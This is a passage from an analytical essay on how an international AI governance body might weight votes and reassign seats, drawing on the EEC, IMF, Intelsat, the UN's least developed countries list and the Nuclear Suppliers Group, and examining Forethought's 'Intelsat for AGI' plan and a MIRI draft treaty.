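power of member i = d_i / (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n)

In 1958 the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, had only six members, so each one's voting power can be worked out by hand. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes.

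Of the 64 possible combinations of the six states, 14 win. The three large states have 12 votes between them, so they win with or without any of the others, which makes eight coalitions. Two large states have only eight votes and need both Belgium and the Netherlands. There are three pairs of large states, and each can win this way with or without Luxembourg, which makes six more.

France belongs to 12 of these coalitions and is decisive in 10. In the other two, Belgium, the Netherlands and the other two large states still have 12 votes if France leaves. Belgium is decisive only in the six coalitions with exactly two large states.

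| State | Votes | Share of votes | Coalitions that lose without it | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy | 4 each | 23.5% each | 10 each | 23.8% each |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 each | 11.8% each | 6 each | 14.3% each |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

Luxembourg had no power because its single vote could never change the result. It would have mattered only if the other states' votes in favor totaled exactly 11, but each of those states had an even number of votes, so they could reach 10 or 12 but never 11.

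For decisions that didn't start with a proposal from the EEC's Commission, the 12 votes also had to come from at least four states. The three large states then needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg. This rule gave Luxembourg an index of 2.4% without changing any state's votes.

Luxembourg also gained power when the EEC grew. In 1973 Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom joined, and the members set new weights, with 41 of 58 votes needed to pass a decision. Luxembourg's two votes meant its share of the total fell to 3.4%, but its power index under the main rule rose from zero to 1.6%. A group that changes its members or weights should therefore recalculate everyone's power, because a state's vote share and its power can move in opposite directions.

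The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although Belgium was much more likely to side with the Netherlands than chance would suggest. It leaves out persuasion and the role of the chair, and the EEC's governments usually looked for consensus anyway. It also doesn't measure how easily a group can act. Under unanimity, all six states would have had equal power, but only one of the 64 possible combinations of votes could have passed anything.

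### Votes in proportion to compute

Suppose four states weight their votes by their compute. A has 75% of the group's total, B has 15%, and C and D have 5% each. Under a simple majority rule, A decides everything, and the other three, like Luxembourg, have votes that can't change the outcome. The result is the same under a two-thirds rule, because A still has enough votes by itself.

One way to shrink A's lead is to use the square root of each state's compute. The square roots are about 8.7, 3.9, 2.2 and 2.2, which gives A 51% of the votes, B 23%, and C and D 13% each. A could still decide alone by simple majority. If decisions need two-thirds, A would need the support of either B or both C and D.

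The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed square-root voting in 1946 for states with different populations. One person's chance of deciding a national vote falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so citizens of large and small countries have about equal influence if each country's power in an international assembly rises with the square root of its population. This reasoning doesn't apply to chips, so using the square root of compute would only be a convenient compromise. It would also penalise states that pool their compute. Four European states with 2% of world compute each would have a combined weight of 5.7, but a weight of only 2.8 if they joined as one member with 8%.

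A cap on the largest vote has a stronger effect. If no state may cast more than 40% and the other members share the excess equally, A has 40%, B about 27%, and C and D about 17% each. Under simple majority rule, A now needs one partner to win, and the other three can outvote it together. B has three times as much compute as C but no more power, since any of the three can give A a majority.

The group could instead keep the original weights and require a second majority by number of states. If a decision needs more than half the weighted votes and the support of three of the four states, A must persuade two others. A also keeps a veto, because the other three have only 25% of the votes.

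| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Power of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Compute shares, simple majority | A alone | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Square roots, simple majority | A alone | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Square roots, two-thirds | A with B, or A with C and D | 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% |
| Compute shares, 86% of votes | A with B | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |
| 40% cap, simple majority | A with any other state, or B, C and D together | 50%, 17%, 17%, 17% |
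| Compute shares, simple majority plus three of four states | A with any two others | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |

The cap is the only rule in the table that lets the others outvote A. B, C and D could then adopt a limit on training that only A's government could enforce, which is the problem that led the great powers to insist on a veto in 1945. Requiring a second majority avoids this and gives the smaller states slightly more power, so it seems the better choice for a group that can't work without its largest member. B might object, since A, C and D could outvote it.

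A high threshold would satisfy B but make the two smallest states powerless. At 86%, A and B must both agree, and their combined 90% is enough to pass anything. B's veto is also fragile. If B's share fell from 15% to 13% and C's rose from 5% to 7%, A, C and D would have 87% and could act without B. An error in counting chips could easily be that large, since estimates of China's share of world compute run from about 5% to 12%, depending on who is credited with the compute. A state that cares about its veto would be wise to have the agreement name it as a veto holder.

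### The IMF: a sixth of the votes and a veto

The United States has about 16.5% of the votes at the IMF, which lends to governments in financial difficulty. It can still block any change to the voting shares, because a change needs 85% of the votes and the other members together have about 83.5%.

Votes depend mainly on quotas, the sums that members commit to the IMF. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota, measured in the IMF's unit of account. All members also receive the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5% of the total. Split among around 190 members, that is about 0.03% each, which helps a tiny island state but doesn't affect the balance among large ones.

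Negotiations over IMF quotas start from a formula. GDP counts for 50%, openness to trade and finance for 30%, the variability of a country's receipts and capital flows for 15%, and its reserves for 5%. The IMF then raises the result to the power of 0.95, which narrows the gaps slightly. If one country scores 100 times as high as another, its calculated share is about 79 times as large, whereas with a square root it would be ten times as large.

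Members can depart from the formula, and actual quotas have lagged well behind changes in the world economy. In December 2010 governments agreed to double total quotas and to shift more than 6% of quota shares towards emerging economies and other under-represented members. China's share of the votes would rise from 3.8% to about 6%, while the American share would hardly change. The reform amended the IMF's founding agreement, so it too needed 85% of the votes. The Obama administration supported it, but Congress didn't approve it until December 2015, five years after the agreement, which held up the change in other countries' votes until January 2016.

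Progress has been even slower since then. The review that ended in 2020 changed no quotas. In the next one, which ended in December 2023, members agreed to raise every quota by 50%. This gives the IMF more permanent money but leaves each member's share the same. China has about 6% of the votes and produces about 17% of the world's output at market exchange rates. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa together have about 14% of the votes, slightly less than the 15% they would need to exceed to block a decision that requires an 85% majority.

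The United States has also kept its veto despite a large fall in its share of the votes. In the 1940s it had about a third of the votes, and amendments needed 80%. By 1978 its share had fallen to about 20%, and members raised the threshold to 85%. The United States would lose its veto if its share fell below 15%, but it can block any new distribution of votes that would cause this.

If an AI group weighted votes by compute and copied the 85% rule for changing those weights, the United States would start far above the blocking level. Its current share is about 72%, so it could lose nearly four-fifths of its votes and still block changes. If members must approve a formula before it takes effect, rising states can use it to argue for more votes, but states that would lose votes can refuse to approve it.

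### Intelsat: votes that followed use

The United States wanted weighted voting in the satellite organisation Intelsat to preserve its dominance. It kept the UN and developing countries out of the founding negotiations, partly because it expected them to prefer one vote per state. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the founders based members' first shares on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which increased the American total because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Intelsat later recalculated the shares automatically.

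Forethought puts the initial American share of the votes at 60.1%. New members could receive at most 17%, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. That guarantee implies a starting share nearer 61%, since 83% of 60.1% is just under 50%.

The founders limited this majority by requiring the American votes plus another 12.5% for 14 kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. The extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on the budget, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves if members hadn't agreed within 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with just its three non-European allies. It had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, whose governments bargained as a bloc.

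European governments had two months to object to a launch and win changes. After that, they could delay it only if another ally joined them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

Intelsat's founding agreements of 1964 were temporary, partly because European governments expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. The operating agreement, in a copy from the Government of Malta, measures use by dividing a member's charges over the previous six months by the number of days for which it paid them. Intelsat reset the shares every 1 March and whenever a member joined or left. A member whose use grew gained votes but also had to invest more. It could ask for a smaller share, but only if other members would take up the difference.

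This link between votes and costs reduced the temptation to exaggerate. A telephone company could gain votes by sending more calls through Intelsat, but it would have to pay for the calls and put up more capital. Weighting votes by compute would similarly discourage inflated claims if each declared chip increased a state's contribution to the group's budget.

The voting rules for Intelsat's Board of Governors appear in JAXA's *Article IX*, a copy of the treaty text published by Japan's space agency. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. Important decisions needed one of two majorities:

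- at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes
- all the governors except three, however many votes those three had.

Suppose the board had 20 governors and the United States used 45% of the system. The United States would cast 40% of the votes, and each of the other 19 governors would gain about 0.26 percentage points. Together, those 19 would have 60% of the votes, which is less than two-thirds. But any 17 governors could pass a decision by the second route, so the United States would need three allies to be sure of blocking it. To pass a decision, it would need at least three allies with about 27% of the votes between them.

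The second route makes this rule more balanced than a 40% cap alone. With only the cap and a two-thirds threshold, a state at the cap would keep a veto, since the other members would hold just 60% of the votes. The second route let an almost united membership overrule Intelsat's largest investor, but a bare majority could not. On procedural questions, each governor had one vote. If members disagreed on whether a question was procedural, the chairman decided, and two-thirds of the governors could overrule him.

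Small states had more influence in the Assembly of Parties, where each government had one vote. According to the treaty text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), the Assembly decided on amendments and gave its views on long-term policy. Substantive decisions needed two-thirds of the governments present and voting. Large users still had extra weight over amendments, because one approved by the Assembly took effect only when accepted by two-thirds of the governments, which together had to hold at least two-thirds of the investment shares. If 85% of the governments accepted an amendment, it took effect regardless of their shares. An AI group could similarly use weighted votes for the inspection budget and a double majority for amendments.

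By July 1996 the American share had fallen further, to 19%, still the largest among Intelsat's 139 member countries, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The United States could no longer block a decision alone, even under the two-thirds rule. Comsat, the private company that represented the United States, told GAO that the organisation usually worked by consensus.

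Intelsat is strong evidence that a leading state can accept a declining share of the vote under rules agreed in advance, but weaker evidence that the United States would do so for AI. In the 1960s the US government cared most about early choices, such as the type of satellite, and was willing to give up influence later. It might not make that trade over AI if it expected its lead to grow or the later decisions to matter more.

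Use of the shared satellites also became a poor measure of a country's importance in telecommunications. By the 1990s fibre-optic cables carried much of the traffic between rich countries, and private companies had launched their own satellites. A state could lose votes in Intelsat simply because its companies had found a better service elsewhere. If AI votes were based on use of a jointly owned data centre, a member would likewise lose votes if it did most of its training in its own facilities.

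Votes based on investment also gave members a reason to protect the organisation from competition. Many of Intelsat's shareholders were national telephone monopolies or government agencies with power over who could provide services in their countries. GAO warned that they had a financial incentive to favour Intelsat over its rivals. Under pressure from those rivals, members privatised Intelsat in 2001. A smaller intergovernmental body, ITSO, has since checked that the company meets its public-service obligations.

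### How the votes work in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's plan for Forethought gives the United States 52% of the equity in a joint AI project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing outside the project, and the remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. The plan allocates votes by equity, but only to countries.

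The United States would decide ordinary questions alone, because they need only a simple majority and it would hold more than half the votes. MacAskill intends this, to make the plan acceptable to the US government and speed up decisions. Ordinary questions may include control over large training runs. The draft treaty requires the project's approval for members' training runs above 10^27 FLOP and lets the project change that threshold, but doesn't list either power among its major decisions. The US could therefore presumably raise or lower the threshold for all members by itself.

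Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. They include choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the files that contain a trained model) and amending the treaty. If the majority is two-thirds of all equity, the US and the eight other founders together just pass, with 67% against the required 66.7%. If those eight hold equal stakes of 1.875% and no other country has votes, any one of them could block a major decision, because the US and the other seven would have only about 65%.

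The result changes if the two-thirds refers only to shares that carry votes. If companies buy the whole 23%, the voting shares add up to 77% of the total. The US holds 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass major decisions alone. It could also do so on the first day, before the project had sold any of the 23%, if unsold shares don't count.

Even this assumes that countries in good standing can vote with their 10%. The draft is unclear, but it lists influence over decisions as an additional benefit of membership, which suggests that they can't. If they can't, and companies buy the full 23%, only 67 points carry votes and the US holds 78% of them. The US would reach two-thirds alone once companies had bought 12 of the 23 points, compared with 22 if those countries could vote.

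In Forethought's summary, the plan guards against this by also requiring the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty text mentions only the requirement for two-thirds of the vote share.

| Rule for major decisions, if only founders vote | Who can pass one | US power | Power of each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all equity | All nine founders | 11% | 11% |
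| Two-thirds of voting shares | The US alone | 100% | 0% |
| Two-thirds of voting shares and six of nine founders | The US with any five others | 25% | 9% |

These figures again assume that the eight smaller founders have equal stakes, which the plan doesn't specify. They show that the United States could have either the same voting power as New Zealand or complete control, depending on how a few missing words are filled in. Even with the equal voting power in the top row, the US could still block everything and decide all ordinary questions. But it couldn't deploy a model if New Zealand objected, and the US government probably wouldn't accept that.

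The version with six founders comes closest to MacAskill's stated goal of American leadership with real limits on the most important decisions. Four of the smaller founders could block a decision together, but one alone could not. This version would also protect the founders if a rich newcomer bought a large stake. Under the draft text, if China bought 15%, it and the US would have 67% and could pass major decisions without any other founder.

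MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the US ignores the votes. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of all founding members could use. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that it would take six of the nine to unlock them. If any one government could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand would have more power to stop the project than its equity suggests, and could use it over an ordinary decision as easily as a major one.

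Governments could easily restore the missing founder requirement before signing the treaty, but they might be unable to afterwards, because an amendment is itself a major decision. If the US could pass major decisions alone, the other founders would need its consent to gain any power over those decisions.

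## How should seats follow when capacity moves between states?

Shares of world compute can change much faster than diplomats usually renegotiate a treaty. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a state holds 4% of world compute and its stock grows fourfold a year, while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold. After t years its share is:

share = (4 × 4^t) / (4 × 4^t + 96 × 2.5^t)

That comes to 9.6% after two years, 14.6% after three and 30.4% after five. Few states could keep this up, since quadrupling every year for five years means 1,024 times as much compute, and the US could slow the growth by refusing export licences. But after three such years, a minor holder would have so much compute that a cap on training could hardly leave it out.

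### How often to review seats

If a seat requires 10% of world compute, this state reaches the threshold about 25 months after the start, so a count at the end of year 2 comes about a month too early. With annual reviews, the state waits only until the end of year 3, but with longer intervals the wait depends heavily on when the reviews fall.

| Seat review | Admission if the first review comes one interval after the start | Admission if a review happens to fall in year 2 |
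|---|---|---|
| Every year | Year 3, with 14.6% | Year 3, with 14.6% |
| Every three years | Year 3, with 14.6% | Year 5, with 30.4% |
| Every five years | Year 5, with 30.4% | Year 7, with 52.8% |

In the worst case, a state with no vote on the rules would host more than half of the world's compute. Five years is too long an interval when compute grows this fast.

Annual counts needn't take much more work. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would have every party update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days, so the figures would already exist. But the draft's review conferences would meet only every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues concede may need to be shorter. The Executive Council wouldn't have to adopt what other parties recommend, and the draft has no rule for changing the Council's members as compute moves.

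A frequent review can still rely on old data. When a UN committee reviewed the list of least developed countries in February 2021, Third World Network reported concerns that the committee had no figures for 2020 and so missed the effects of Covid-19. A year's delay in data on chips would matter even more.

### Keeping seats from flickering

Annual reviews have the opposite fault of reacting to tiny changes. Suppose the example also includes an older member with exactly 10% of world compute, whose stock grows 2.5-fold a year like that of every state except the rising one. After one year its share slips to 9.8% because the rising state grows faster. A single 10% threshold would remove it over a difference far smaller than the error in any chip count.

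The usual correction is to set the exit threshold below the entry threshold. The group could also require a newcomer to meet the entry threshold two years in a row, so that a temporary jump doesn't earn a seat. Under those rules, with entry at 10% and exit below 5%, the two states would fare as follows.

| Year | Rising state's share | Older member's share | Who sits under a single 10% test | Who sits with entry at 10% for two years and exit below 5% |
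|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 10.0% | Older member | Older member |
| 1 | 6.3% | 9.8% | Neither | Older member |
| 2 | 9.6% | 9.4% | Neither | Older member |
| 3 | 14.6% | 8.9% | Rising state | Older member |
| 4 | 21.4% | 8.2% | Rising state | Both |
| 5 | 30.4% | 7.2% | Rising state | Both |
| 6 | 41.1% | 6.1% | Rising state | Both |
| 7 | 52.8% | 4.9% | Rising state | Rising state |

The older member stays six more years and overlaps with the newcomer for three of them, which gives the newcomer time to learn from it. But the rising state waits a year longer, and has more than a fifth of world compute by the time it takes its seat. The rule also treats equal states differently, because a state that hovers between 9.5% and 10.5% keeps a seat it already has but might never win one.

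The UN's list of least developed countries (LDCs), whose members receive aid and trade preferences, works in a similar way. In 2021 a country met the income test for joining at $1,018 per person or less and the income test for leaving at $1,222 or more, so a country at $1,100 met neither test (UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, 2021). To leave, a country normally has to pass two of three tests (income, human assets and vulnerability) at two consecutive reviews, which are held every three years (United Nations, *LDC Graduation*).

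The second review catches countries whose progress didn't last. In March 2024 the UN committee found that Angola, Timor-Leste and Zambia no longer met the criteria for leaving the list (United Nations, *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions*). Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania met them for the first time and must wait for the 2027 review. If they then get the five-year preparation period that the committee recommended for Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal, they will leave around 2032, eight years after first qualifying. *Graduation Must Be a Springboard, Not a Stumbling Block* (Fatima, 2025) notes that only eight countries left the list between 1971 and December 2025.

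An AI group could copy the paired thresholds but not that timetable, because world compute would increase about 14,000-fold in eight years if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year.

Averaging several years of data also smooths out short dips. Suppose the rising state wins its seat, but after year 5 foreign suppliers stop selling it chips and its stock stays the same while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold a year. Its share falls to 14.9% in year 6, 6.5% in year 7, 2.7% in year 8 and 1.1% in year 9. A single 10% test removes it in year 7. The 5% exit threshold delays removal to year 8, and applying that threshold to a three-year average delays it to year 9. Using both safeguards would therefore let the state keep its vote after its share had fallen to 2.7%. The two safeguards address much the same problem, so the group should probably choose one.

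A minimum term protects a member from losing its seat soon after winning it. Without one, a government could read several months of secret findings and then have to leave before it had learned the work. A three-year term would also make it harder for a rival to unseat a new member by cancelling chip sales. But if a member's compute collapsed, the group would have to keep that member until the minimum term ended.

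The group must also decide whether a newcomer replaces an existing member or gets an added seat. If the number of seats is fixed, the rising state in the table has to wait until the older member falls below 5% in year 7. An added seat, like those the IAEA and ICAO created for China, would let the rising state join three years earlier but make the group larger. A share test itself limits that growth. While the United States has 72% of world compute, no more than two other states can reach 10%, and no more than five can stay above 5%. If the American share fell a lot, more states could qualify, and the group might need a higher threshold to stay small.

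### Why a declining member may refuse

All these rules require sitting members to share power or give it up, and a member with a veto can refuse. Offering that member something in return may not win its agreement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that a bargain can fail even when both sides would gain from it and neither is bluffing.

In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining one divide something they both want. War is costly, so there is always a division that both prefer to fighting. But the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger, whatever it has promised, and no higher authority can hold it to its word. The declining state may therefore fight early. In Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, though it may not fear being attacked.

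Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but Austria and Germany could not have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon claims that this probably made the German government more willing to risk war, though not that it caused the First World War by itself.

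Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before a declining state does better by fighting now than by waiting. Suppose two states each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. A state that fights now can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the total. If it waits and its rival's chance of winning rises to 80%, the rival can demand 64% (80% of 80%), which leaves only 36%, so fighting now is better. If the rival's chance rises only to 70%, it can demand 56%, which leaves 44%, so waiting is better.

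For states that care enough about the future, the condition for fighting is:

Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, then to cause war, a rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points from one round of bargaining to the next. A large shift can be peaceful if it happens in small enough steps.

In an AI group, "fighting" could mean leaving the agreement, cutting off chips or, at worst, attacking data centres. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the worst case and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The model fits seats less well, because compute isn't the same as a chance of winning and nobody can reliably estimate d. It still shows what would make a bargain over seats difficult.

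Suppose the rising state in the example asks for a seat in year 2 and promises to respect the older member's veto for ten years. By year 7 it has more than half of the world's compute and can threaten to leave unless the older member gives up its veto. The older member can foresee this in year 2, and its veto is most useful while the veto can still keep the newcomer out.

A seat with a veto also gives its holder more bargaining power over everything the group decides afterwards. Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell adds that transfers needn't cause a breakdown if each changes the balance of power only slightly, but a sudden jump can. A veto is therefore harder to transfer than weighted votes, because it moves all at once while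 votes can shift by a percentage point a year.

Keeping the rising state out has its own risks. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that in Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state prefers peace because it gains by waiting. An excluded state might therefore wait, build, and demand better terms when it has 30% of world compute instead of 10%. But the paper also notes that weak but rising states have gone to war, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War, so members couldn't count on the excluded state to wait.

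One way out, Fearon suggests, is for the rising state to transfer some of its new strength. European powers once did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain some too. A rising AI power could put part of its new capacity in a third country that could seize or destroy it. Scher and colleagues list this among the ways to deter withdrawal, along with mutual kill switches and chips that need several countries' approval to keep running. These measures are more convincing than a promise because the rising state can't easily take them back, but it may refuse them for the same reason.

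### When an automatic rule helps

Founders can avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance that seats will follow a formula. The technical staff might publish a count every January, an independent panel might settle challenges by April, and seats might change hands in July without a vote.

If members must vote to move a seat, a declining member can keep it by voting no, as any permanent member of the Security Council can block a change to the UN Charter. If the seat moves automatically, the declining member has to break the agreement to keep it. Intelsat reset its investment shares automatically every year, whereas IMF members have to approve any change in quotas.

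Annual adjustment also divides the change into smaller steps, an approach that Powell's result supports. The rising state gains 2 to 9 percentage points of world compute a year in the first five years, compared with 26 points between five-yearly reviews. To benefit fully, the group would have to phase in some membership powers, for example by giving the rising state observer status at 5%, a vote at 10% and a share in any blocking power only at 15%.

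The formula needs protection from sitting members, who could raise the entry threshold to 25% in year 3, when the rising state first passes 10%. The agreement could delay any change to the formula for five years, which would make it harder for members to target a particular candidate.

Governments can agree on a rule for moving seats most easily before they know who will lose by it. The third, fourth and fifth seats are uncertain in this way, since South Korea, France or the UAE might gain or lose one within a decade. The United States faces much less uncertainty because it knows that, under a formula based on compute, it can only lose its current lead.

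The UN can remove a country from its list of least developed countries (LDCs) without that country's consent, although it takes the country's concerns into account, as Global Policy Watch's *LDCs and Their Graduation* (2022) explains. But the General Assembly still makes the final decision, and those countries have little power to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state that designs most of the world's AI chips would have much more power to do so.

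A state that loses its seat will stay in the group only if membership is still worth more to it than independence. Suppose a state values membership with a seat at 100 and membership without one at 70. If it values independence at 60, it will stay after losing its seat, but if it values independence at 80, it will leave. A state that has lost most of its compute will often have poor alternatives to membership, so the rule should work best on the states it is most likely to unseat. The rule is more dangerous when a state has few chips at home but controls something the others need, such as chipmaking machines.

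The formula would be most dangerous when applied to China, whose share is only just over 5% if the group credits chips to their owners. A small counting error could put China below the exit threshold, and Scher and colleagues consider any agreement without China unviable. The founders would do better to exempt the United States and China from the formula and apply it to the other seats. Other states would reasonably resent the exemption, but no formula could force either power to remain.

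The group can make leaving less attractive. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A powerful government might ignore that duty. Making the loss of a seat less damaging seems more promising. A former member could keep the right to read reports and speak at meetings for several years, which would raise the 70 in the example instead of lowering the 80.

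Lipscy also argues, in *Renegotiating the World Order*, that competition from other organisations explains why some international institutions accept fundamental change and others resist it, using cases that include the IMF, the UN and Intelsat. If an AI group controlled nearly all access to chips, an excluded state would have no real alternative and the members would have little reason to admit it. A rival group would give the excluded state more leverage but weaken control over training.

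An expiry date for the whole agreement is a cruder solution, but unlike a formula, it lets members change the kind of seats altogether if the founders chose the wrong one. In Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project, the founding treaty is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Until then, the founders' equity stays fixed, however much compute moves between them.

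The weak point is the timing. If AGI is as powerful as MacAskill expects, the state with the most control over it could dictate the new terms, so the other founders would be safer bargaining before it exists. The draft also sets no fallback if they miss the deadline. Nobody could veto the transition if the date were fixed and the old rules continued under a temporary elected council until members agreed on new ones.

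### Building compute to win a seat

Awarding seats based on compute gives governments another reason to buy chips. At the end of 2025 the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. A state with 8% of them could have reached 10% by adding about 440,000. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would have cost around $14 billion.

Keeping the seat would cost much more. If the rest of the world's stock grew 2.5-fold the next year, the state would have to add about 3.1 million H100-equivalents to stay at 10%. These would cost $96 billion at the same price, though newer chips would probably be cheaper for the same performance. Hardly any government would spend that much on a seat alone. The incentive matters mainly for states close to 10%, which already want data centres for other reasons and might build somewhat larger ones.

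Under this test, when one state adds chips, every other state's share also falls. The extra 440,000 chips would push a member with exactly 10% down to 9.8%, so it too would have to build more to keep its seat. A fixed requirement, such as a million H100-equivalents, wouldn't cause this particular race, but it would admit more and more states as world compute grew.

Building any extra capacity is awkward for a group that exists to restrain AI. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Forethought's plan mentions a bargaining tactic in which democratic countries could buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in an international project.

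One possible remedy is to credit only chips that inspectors have checked, which would give states a reason to declare hidden chips and perhaps to avoid building in secret. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's stock and the group offered an amnesty, declaring them would raise China's credited total by half. The agreement would have to count chips differently from the MIRI draft, which treats broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. That rule is prudent for arms control, but here it would let a state use broken chips to qualify for a seat. More importantly, inspected chips still add to a state's capacity, and a government that left the agreement could use them for a forbidden training run.

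Capping the credit works better for weighted votes than for seats, because each additional chip would otherwise bring more voting power. A state seeking a seat gains only a safety margin by going far above 10%. The group could instead limit how fast a state's credited compute may grow. If it credited the rising state with no more than threefold growth a year, that state would pass 10% in year 6 instead of year 3. By then it would have 41% of world compute, so the group would have addressed the incentive to build by denying a major power a seat.

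Rewarding compliance seems the best of these options. A state might qualify at 6% instead of 10% if inspectors had found no serious breach for two years in a row. The rising state could then take a seat in year 2 with 9.6%, two years earlier than under the ordinary rule, and opening its sites to inspectors would help it as much as building new ones. Inspectors, not sitting members, should decide whether a state has complied, because members that wanted to keep a rival out could always claim to have found a breach. States with hardly any compute can easily comply with a training cap, so the rule still needs a minimum threshold.

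The group can also reward restraint without giving out votes. Under Forethought's plan, a country in good standing receives its share of the profits even if it has no chips. But the plan also lets only members buy frontier chips. If seats depended on a compute test, members could secure their own by buying chips that outsiders couldn't.

### If capability depends less on compute

A formula based on compute could keep moving seats smoothly after compute has stopped measuring what matters. Better algorithms don't necessarily cause this problem. If every state can train the same model with a third of the chips, their shares of compute still show which of them can train the largest models.

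The problem begins when states with small shares of the world's compute can build something dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and a state's own stock grows 2.5-fold, the fraction of the needed compute that the state holds grows 7.5-fold a year. A state with a fiftieth of the compute needed for a dangerous capability would have enough after two years, even though its share of the world total might not have changed. The MIRI draft requires monitoring above 16 chips, a limit that would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to provide the same protection.

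A new approach to AI could break the link between computing capacity and AI capability more suddenly. Scher and colleagues warn that methods other than deep learning, the basis of today's models, may need far fewer chips. A state that discovered one might never pass a 10% test, and automatic reassignment would keep giving seats to owners of large data centres.

Measuring capability directly would be more accurate but would create a worse incentive, because a state could win a seat by building a dangerous model. It would be safer to check the compute test regularly and give it an end date. The MIRI draft would already let the technical body evaluate models trained with different amounts of compute. If compute no longer predicted capability in those evaluations, the test could lapse after a year unless members agreed on a replacement.

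Who had a reason to compromise would again depend on what happened to the seats by default when the formula lapsed. If the existing members kept them, they could block every new measure. If the seats instead went to an election among all the parties, the members at risk would have a strong reason to agree on a new test before the year ended.

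## How could states be admitted, suspended or removed?

A formula can be used to reallocate seats as chips move between countries, but deciding whether to trust an applicant or how to respond when a member breaks the rules takes judgement. In most organisations, the existing members make both decisions. The outcome of a breach case depends heavily on whether the accused state can vote. A member can usually withdraw without the others' consent after a notice period.

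### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on exports of nuclear materials and technology. It had 48 participating governments in May 2026, according to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). They admit new members by consensus, so any one of the 48 can block an applicant.

India has sought to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) since 2016 for strategic legitimacy, advanced nuclear technology and energy security, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank. India has nuclear weapons and never signed the NPT. The group's membership criteria include belonging to the NPT or a nuclear-weapon-free zone, accepting comprehensive IAEA safeguards, and being able to export nuclear goods, according to The News' *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*. Members meeting in Seoul in June 2016 did not decide on India's application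 and agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, World Nuclear News reported in *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

Accounts differ on who is blocking India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to a headline in ThePrint's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the United States claims that India meets every qualification and that China's veto is stopping it. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, also names Switzerland and Austria as reluctant. When admission requires consensus, one state's open opposition can spare other reluctant states from having to object.

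India was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to its membership, according to Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026). Many members, including the United States, had by then supported India's admission for ten years.

India has much of the trade that membership might bring. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lets members sell India nuclear fuel and technology for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. But the exemption gave India no vote on later rules. In 2011, over India's objections, the members agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to parties to the NPT. If a state accepted inspections in return for AI chips but had no seat in the AI group, members could change the terms of sale over its objections too.

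Consensus also makes the order of admission important. Pakistan applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 as well, and India could have kept Pakistan out if it had joined first. Georgia, which joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2000, held up Russia's entry until 2011, when the two agreed on how to monitor trade through Georgia's breakaway regions. Georgia could do this because WTO members in practice wait for consensus, although the rules allow admission by a two-thirds vote.

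### Admission by vote or by right

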